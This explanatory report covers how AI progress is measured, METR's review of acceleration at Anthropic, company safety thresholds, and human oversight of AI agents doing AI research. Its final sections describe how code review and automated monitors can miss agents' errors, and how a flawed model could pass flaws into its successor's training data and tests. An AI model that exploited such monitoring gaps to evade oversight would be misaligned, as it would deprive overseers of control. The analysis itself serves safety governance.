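The doubling time has been shorter in recent years, which suggests that progress has sped up. A one-hour horizon grows to 3.6 hours after a year if it doubles every 196 days, and to 17 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

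But changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. (The two estimates of the doubling time since 2019 agree partly because METR did not retest the earliest models and reused their old results.) Comparisons of doubling times are therefore reliable only if both come from the same tasks.

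### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measure depends on knowing how long people take to do each task, which most benchmarks do not record. Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, but Understanding AI points out that it is hard to tell by how much. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who took different exams. It estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty together, rating a test as harder when able models fail it and a model as more able when it passes hard tests. This puts models and tests on one scale, even if no model has taken every test.

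Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that uses the same theory:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The curve has the same S shape as METR's, but METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans, while item response theory estimates it from the models' own results.

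Epoch AI scaled the mathematics index to match the ECI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Individual ECI scores are uncertain by several points. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 134.3, but Epoch AI gives a range from 129.9 to 138.7. One unusually good model is therefore poor evidence that the pace of progress has changed.

### Reading acceleration from a slope

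On either measure, researchers plot models by release date and draw a line through the best ones. The line is straight if progress is steady and bends upward if progress is accelerating. For time horizons, they first take the logarithm, so that each doubling covers the same distance on the chart. Otherwise, on a chart in plain hours, a horizon that doubled at a constant rate would curve upward too.

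The ECI has a similar problem, because going from 130 to 131 may be easier or harder than going from 160 to 161. When researchers say that progress on such an index has doubled in speed, they mean that models gain twice as many points a year, which is less definite than saying that a car covers twice as many miles in an hour.

Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checking how well each predicted the following months. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the machine-learning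 problems, where models have only five attempts and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration. It warns that the measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024 and growth in time horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. Developers were putting more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. This is a good explanation for the acceleration, and it does not require AI to do any research. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. A laboratory can increase the computing it uses for a small item much faster than its whole budget, but only for a while.

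A trend that combines several companies can also accelerate when none of them has. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen with Anthropic's share even if neither company had sped up. A record of the best model from any company could likewise accelerate when a faster-improving company takes the lead. Tracking a single company avoids this problem.

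### What happens when the tests run out

A benchmark saturates when models get nearly everything right. In the item response formula with *a* = 1, a model whose ability is 3 units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 95% of the time. This rises to 98% at 4 units and 99% at 5. Each step is an equal gain in ability, but a few badly written questions would be enough to hide the difference in scores.

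METR is running short of difficult tasks too. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. It has timed people on five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

With so few hard tasks, small decisions have a large effect on the time horizons measured for the newest models. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to 7.2, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of optimization problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. At 89 days per doubling, the difference equals about two months of progress.

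The shape of the fitted curve can also affect horizon estimates in odd ways. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better performance, because the curve became steeper. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR examined would lower the 50% horizons of recent models, though generally within METR's wide margins of error.

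These errors would matter less if they affected all models equally. If every measured horizon were twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would still be correct. But if only the newest horizons are too long, progress appears to speed up when it hasn't. Saturation can also hide a real acceleration, because two models that both solve nearly every task look almost the same.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

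Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. The debate about its effect on the trend therefore focused on its score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes the company's internal benchmarks. That score was well above the previous trend line.

Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration depended on where it started the new line. With a break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The steeper line covers only two months, so its slope would have been roughly half as steep if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later.

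Todd noted that Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index, but was on trend in a chart by Ramez Naam. A reader replied that both used the same data, which Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare Claude with models from OpenAI and Google. Both results can be right, because a company that jumps above its own past trend may only be catching up with the industry trend.

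Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. It was still unclear whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, after which progress would continue at the old rate from a higher level, or the start of a steeper trend. Only results from later models could settle this, and Anthropic had not released most of those models when METR began studying the question.

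### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its main questions were whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon slow that progress. It published its assessment on 5 November.

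The data included scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency over time, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, according to the list Mowshowitz reproduces. METR also held about 15 interviews. It accepts free model access from AI companies but no payment. But it depended on Anthropic for its evidence, and the company turned down a few of its requests.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the AECI, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers error in fitting the trend line but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating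 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

The unreleased models provide the best evidence that AI progress did more than jump once, at Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that one could still argue from the public models alone that the jump at Mythos Preview was the only change, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that including them also raised the estimated speed-up above the 1.7-fold figure in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5. Someone who could test only released models would have detected the acceleration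 later and measured a smaller one.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, about when Epoch AI found the earlier bend in the ECI, so the doubling seems to come on top of the gains from reasoning models. But METR says it may have given too little weight to reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If the normal rate for that period were 20% higher, the speed-up would be 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

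METR is less sure that the acceleration extends beyond well-specified tasks. The AECI focuses on work that is easy to check, and laboratories can train models directly on such work. In its time-horizon research, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The rate at which Anthropic's models improve could therefore have doubled for solving programming problems but risen much less for deciding which problems are worth solving.

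The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The team did not fully agree on how to weigh the evidence, and METR attributes the twofold estimate to most but not all of the project's staff.

### Why METR rules out training compute

METR had Anthropic's figures and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Greater computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation, but laboratories have been increasing training compute for years, and steady growth should contribute a steady amount of progress. Compute would have to start growing faster than before to cause an acceleration.

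If METR is right, progress from everything other than training compute must have more than doubled in speed. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year, 8 from growing compute and 7 from better algorithms and data. If it now rises by 30 and compute still contributes 8, algorithms and data must contribute 22, about three times as much as before. The numbers are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies whenever steady growth in compute accounts for part of the progress.

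METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely, because ideas become harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. For progress to accelerate anyway, some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. AI labor is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, bought more chips for experiments or had a run of good ideas. None of these would show up as faster growth in training compute.

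### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

According to Infobae, METR believes that AI causes most of the current acceleration and estimates its share at about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is compatible with the company's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work, although METR found in a separate review that the August report understated the overall acceleration.

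In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model in October estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported half that. METR calls the polls very weak evidence, because people answered without much thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

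Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, its effect on the pace of progress would depend on how large a productivity gain it takes to double that pace. Anthropic's system card implied that it takes a 40-fold gain, in which case a 12-fold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast. Redwood Research guessed that a fivefold gain is enough, which would make progress 2.9 times as fast. The two results span most of METR's range.

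Output data have similar weaknesses. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic assumptions to the eightfold increase in code per person. The analysis found that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, and Anthropic's own caveat about the eightfold figure implies that the new code may not meet that condition.

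The timing somewhat supports METR's view that AI's contribution has grown. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But the acceleration at Anthropic apparently began for other reasons. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI.

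Detecting a speed-up is much easier than finding its cause. To detect one, METR compares this year's progress with that of earlier years, both of which it can measure. To attribute the speed-up to AI, it has to compare this year's progress with what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe. The ideal test would be an experiment in which some teams work with Claude and others work without it. But software developers who refused to work without AI have already undermined a much smaller METR experiment, and a laboratory racing its competitors would be very unlikely to take Claude away from half its researchers for a year.

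The causes also depend on one another. Suppose that extra chips alone would make research 1.2 times as fast, that AI alone would do the same, and that together they make it twice as fast, because AI agents can write many more experiments and the extra chips can run them. Removing either one would eliminate 80% of the speed-up, so AI and the chips could each be said to account for 80% of it. A figure like METR's cannot show whether the causes of Anthropic's speed-up interact in this way.

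AI's contribution to research is especially hard to measure while AI works mainly as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that this is mostly how AI speeds up their research, and METR understands that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. If an agent independently discovered a better training method, METR could measure what the method added. But when a researcher has an idea during a conversation with Claude and asks Claude to test it, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. The staff also reported "signs of life" in autonomous work, which METR takes to mean that larger contributions could come soon.

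Whether progress keeps getting faster depends partly on what sped it up. A pace doubled by a burst of hiring might settle at the new rate, whereas if AI doubled it, better models could speed up research again, unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the gain, as in the growth model. METR found no convincing evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would become a bottleneck within 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

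### What Anthropic redacted

The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any nonpublic information from METR's report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings relied on it. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but left METR free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

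METR concedes at the start of the assessment (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to fit it together. Full publication would have let other experts form their own view, though it might not have settled the matter.

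Despite the redactions, outsiders can examine the evidence that progress has sped up, because the public version relies mainly on the AECI. They have much less information about the causes, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, while accepting that they make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the company should not reveal exactly what is driving the speed-up, because the information is commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. McCandlish called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

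The roadmap argument is strong for technical details. If a particular training method explains much of the acceleration, publishing it would help every competitor. The argument is weaker for summary figures, such as how much of the speed-up came from hiring, because they would be of little use to anyone trying to copy Anthropic. Yet METR says the redactions also prevented it from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

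Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation, wished it had redacted less, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full report. Lawmakers who read it in confidence could question the evidence without revealing it to competitors. McCandlish said that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress.

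## Turning measurements into early warnings

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled became public about a year after the speedup began. The agenda calls for a measurement that would warn of recursive self-improvement before it starts. Developers try to get such warnings by setting thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability or speed at which they promise to review or change what they do.

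### What makes a warning useful

A developer has to set the threshold before its models reach it. After that, people with a product to release and competitors to beat can always find a reason why the latest result is not yet alarming. Crossing the threshold also has to trigger some action, and the threshold has to be low enough to leave time for that action. A company can commission an outside review within weeks, but making its systems secure against foreign intelligence agencies may take years.

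False alarms matter too, because a company that halts work over a statistical fluke will probably take the next warning less seriously. If a company checks a noisy measurement every quarter, and each check has an independent 5% chance of showing a false crossing, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is 46%. Waiting for two crossings in a row cuts that to less than 3%, but delays a real warning by three months.

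### How much can change between reports

A calculation with Anthropic's Automation Index shows why three months may be too long to wait. For the index, Claude uses the company's work records to estimate the share of AI research that it leads. This estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the share started at exactly 1% and follows a logistic curve, the S-shape often seen in the spread of new technologies.

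On a logistic curve, the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it does not) double at regular intervals. If p is Claude's share after t months and d is the doubling time in months, then:

p / (1 − p) = (1/99) · 2^(t/d)

The odds went from 1/99 in February to 26/74 in August, a 35-fold increase. That is slightly more than five doublings in six months, so d is about 1.2 months. A share of 90% means odds of 9, about 26 times the August level, which would take another 4.7 doublings, or about five and a half months.

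| Month | Share of the work Claude leads (illustration) |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% |
| May 2026 | 6% |
| August 2026 | 26% |
| November 2026 | 67% |
| February 2027 | 92% |

A company that waited until November to confirm the August figure would find Claude already leading two-thirds of the work. With yearly reports, the public would see 1% one February and 92% the next. Claude would still be under human supervision, since leading a task is one level short of doing it autonomously. But anyone who wanted to prepare for full automation would have had no warning.

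Publication adds more delay. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and the information in each report may be up to 30 days old when it is published. The latest published figures could therefore be seven months old just before a new report appears. In the illustration, Claude's share rises from 6% to 79% in the seven months from May to December.

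Many other curves fit the same two points. Anthropic said only that the February share was below 1%, and if it was 0.1%, Claude would pass 90% in little more than three months. If half of the work is of a kind Claude cannot lead, the curve would instead level off at 50%. It would reach 34% in September, compared with 39% without the ceiling, and rating errors could easily hide a difference that small. By November the two curves would be at 44% and 67%. Monthly figures would show the first sign of trouble sooner, but it might still take a quarter to know which curve the company was on. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, is slower than the illustration and has Claude leading the research by the middle of 2027.

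### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold in Anthropic's policy does not depend on the share of work that Claude leads. It covers AI able to do all the work of a large, first-rate research team, or to "dramatically accelerate" it, in fields where rapid advances could threaten international security. Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, partly because it is easier to assess there and partly because faster AI progress could bring on the other dangers quickly. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, a model crosses the threshold in either of two ways:

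- **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost.
- **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with both "the rate we'd expect" and "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed", in each case without significant help from AI. It must also be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, so that if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

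Extended progress means progress over at least three generations of models. The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed before the doubling shows up in its data, which makes the threshold better suited to early warning. The second condition requires only that AI's role be plausible, so Anthropic can act without proving what caused the speed-up.

In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate, a laboratory might normally use three times as much computing power each year and make its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which would normally take three years.

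To produce that much extra algorithmic progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labor speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that, or roughly four- to ninefold. The required speedup rises over time because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra puts it at about tenfold by the autumn of 2026.

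If this is right, staff speed could serve as an earlier signal, since it would have to rise severalfold before the pace of progress doubled. But companies mostly measure staff speed by asking people, who tend to overestimate it. Estimates of the gain needed also vary widely. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview implied a fortyfold gain, four times Cotra's figure for the autumn.

### A number that has moved

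Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times, which shows how hard it is to fix a useful number in advance. It first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and another for a dramatic acceleration. By 10 February 2026 it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the entry-level threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote on the policy's web page that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", although it still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

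Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version described the acceleration as making two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress, which is a much higher threshold if Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right. The current version has no separate threshold for entry-level research.

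In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but everything else slowed down, leaving overall progress level. It reasoned that the two effects might go on cancelling out. This is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to catch, in the changelog's words, "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but it means that heavy dependence on AI does not trigger the threshold if progress stays at its old pace. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

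The latest wording of the threshold took effect one week before the date of Anthropic's next assessment, so that assessment did not test its models against a number fixed long in advance. Some of the revisions corrected real ambiguities, and none of this shows that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it.

### What crossing it requires

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. It does not oblige the company to stop training. These goals include ambitious research projects on security, central logs of all critical AI development that AI checks for suspicious behavior, and systematic tests of how Claude behaves. Anthropic calls the goals public targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. It had launched the security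 projects by April 2026.

In the policy, Anthropic also says that every leading developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that even thieves backed by a major state, or its own chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet this standard alone, because pausing while others continued might make the world less safe. But it promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a model at this threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

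If a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic has removed information from its Risk Report that an outsider would need to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see a fuller version and publish an opinion. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it can conclude that its models are below it without triggering the review that might contradict that conclusion. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for a review whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report, and urged it to do so next time.

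The policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. The 30 days start at the determination, so a slow decision also delays the warning. The policy suggests that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter requirements. The Automation Index could supply one. For example, if the share of AI-led work rose above a set level, Anthropic would have to publish that share every month.

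### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

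That fivefold test can confirm an acceleration but comes too late to warn of one, and OpenAI's framework describes it as a lagging indicator. Anthropic's threshold, twice the earlier pace, should be reached much sooner. But OpenAI made the stronger commitment, which was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had one critical level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. Another covered AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same total cost. The acceleration level had no number, so the company would have to decide afterwards how much acceleration was substantial. But the framework dealt with lead time more directly than Anthropic's policy does. It called for separate alert thresholds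 in the company's tests, set low enough that crossing one would show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

All three companies distinguish AI that speeds up research from AI that can replace the researchers. Research could be accelerating substantially before AI replaces researchers. At Anthropic, for example, METR found that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people.

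### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assessed the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic kept that rating "with noticeably less conviction" than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The company therefore had to rely more on its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its work. Benzinga reported that this estimate was still below a doubling.

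Anthropic had taken the same position on a single model in July. It wrote in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, was "not close to substituting" for the company's scientists and engineers, and had not crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published an updated review alongside the original.

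METR carried out the outside review of the August report in November, as part of its eleven weeks of access to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

These two findings are compatible. The threshold marks when a company should have stronger protections ready for models that may soon follow, and current models can cross it while still being fairly safe. Luisa Rodriguez, host of a podcast from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. If the July models had crossed the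 threshold, the deadline for those preparations had passed before the Risk Report came out.

### How Anthropic and METR reached different answers

Part of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. Anthropic reported in August that it did not believe its work was twice as fast, whereas METR asked whether it plausibly was. A person who put the chance at 40% could agree with both. METR's standard is more useful for an early warning, because a company that waits until it believes it has crossed the threshold will often have crossed it some time earlier. The policy mixes the two standards, counting progress that Anthropic only expects and an attribution that is only plausible, but it leaves the overall determination to the company.

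Hindsight probably played a role as well. When Anthropic assessed its July models, Model 2 was its newest. METR could also look at Models 3 and 4, which finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express. A weakness of any threshold based on a rate of progress is that a change in the rate becomes clear only after later models arrive.

The threshold's wording also leaves room for disagreement, because it defines a doubling against two different baselines, the earlier pace of progress and the pace without AI. By METR's central estimates, Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Taken literally, these figures fall slightly short of a doubling on the first comparison and well short on the second. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, overall progress would have to reach about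 2.7 times the earlier pace to meet both.

METR's uncertainty range extends to a threefold pace, which would pass both, so its "plausible" fits even this strict reading. The word also fits the sixfold productivity gain that staff using Mythos 5 had reported, which is within the four- to ninefold range that Cotra calculates for a doubling of progress. However, METR gives such polls little weight.

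Cotra went further than METR and concluded from METR's public report, without having seen the redacted evidence, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by the autumn. This conclusion is strongest if one compares progress with the company's own past and takes into account the words "or expect", because 1.9 is close to 2 and METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead.

### The risk of a false alarm

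The speed-up might be real without being a sign of recursive self-improvement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings with a different history of the two leading companies. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed this to coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the public scores of released models. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

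On this account, the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. The baseline also matters, because the policy compares progress with the fastest extended rate "we've observed". If that includes OpenAI's rate after 2024, Anthropic's pace is far from double it.

METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If reasoning training was responsible instead, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new rate, but waiting to find out would use up the lead time the threshold is meant to provide. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait, because nostalgebraist's explanation would matter only if it were convincing enough to make a substantial role for AI implausible.

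### From "not crossed" to "imminently"

Anthropic's position shifted quickly during the autumn. About six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. In a filing for its share sale in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra reports. A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, so its language may be more cautious than a technical judgment.

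Sam McCandlish promised a fuller answer on 5 November. In the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the company's forthcoming analysis of its own progress would cover where the company stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy and announce new steps on safety and security.

Outside experts had been surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, Mowshowitz notes. A company can cross the threshold by expecting a doubling, so the threshold gives little lead time if well-informed people do not expect one. Less than three months passed between Anthropic's August report and its statement that it might imminently cross the threshold, less than the minimum interval its policy sets between Risk Reports.

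## Human oversight of automated AI research

Anthropic wrote in its November filing that it might soon cross its threshold. According to Infobae, the company also wrote that it does not foresee being able to use Claude safely to build one generation of frontier models after another without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. It was considering changing its policy to keep people in charge. The agenda's governance question is how people could keep "meaningful visibility into and control over" AI systems that improve themselves.

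Anthropic still plans to hand over more of the work to Claude. In a filing quoted by Business Standard, it told investors that its safety techniques would let it get "substantially more leverage from Claude than we do today". After a close reading of the original prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that automating AI development is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan succeeds, its staff would have to oversee more and more work while doing less of it themselves.

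### Why automation strains oversight

In GovAI's paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as people understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI's output for errors. These two parts roughly match the agenda's "visibility" and "control". The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets.

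The amount of unchecked work can grow even while people check more than before. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 code changes each week and their colleagues submit 1,000. Agents then raise submissions to 3,000, and better tools let the reviewers read 2,000, which leaves 1,000 changes unread each week.

Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. In June, the company predicted that once Claude's code was as good as its engineers', they would stop writing code and only review it. When reviewers fall behind, a company can let finished work wait, losing some of the speed it gained, or have AI do part of the reviewing. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer, but the company's own test showed that it would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents. The reviewer may also share blind spots with the Claude model that wrote the code.

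Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study of how human review of AI-written code could fail. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied accident-prevention methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer, pieced together from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why. The reviewer reads the explanation first and tends to accept it, which makes the review less independent. Over months, AI-written code and tests also accumulate in the codebase, where both agents and reviewers use them as a guide to what is normal. If the agents consistently overlook some kind of error, the tests meant to catch it may eventually miss it too. The study does not show how often oversight has failed in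 these ways.

A flaw could also pass from one model to the next. Claude already generates training data and automates evaluations and safety audits, according to Business Standard. A flawed model could put its flaw into its successor's training data and then help write the tests that the successor has to pass. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such errors would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Clark's calculation of how alignment errors build up over generations did not include any correction, which human oversight is supposed to provide.

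Automation also makes some kinds of oversight easier. A company can watch agents continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Researchers who no longer write code could spend that time checking it, though Chan and colleagues note that researchers might instead use the time to make models more capable. Reasoning from first principles cannot settle whether the gap will grow or shrink.

### Anthropic's monitoring figures

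Anthropic tried to measure how well it oversees the agents that do research and engineering on its systems, and published some data in September in the same post as its Automation Index. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three measures Anthropic used.

| Measure | Meaning | Anthropic's figure for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agents' actions that a monitor checks | 100% |
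| Latency | How long the check takes | Usually seconds, before the action goes ahead |
| Escalation rate | How often monitoring flags something for closer review | 1 to 2 transcripts per 1,000 |

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total and 700 a day.

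A second, offline system reviews transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It is meant to catch immediate threats as well as problems that develop gradually or involve several agents. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person.

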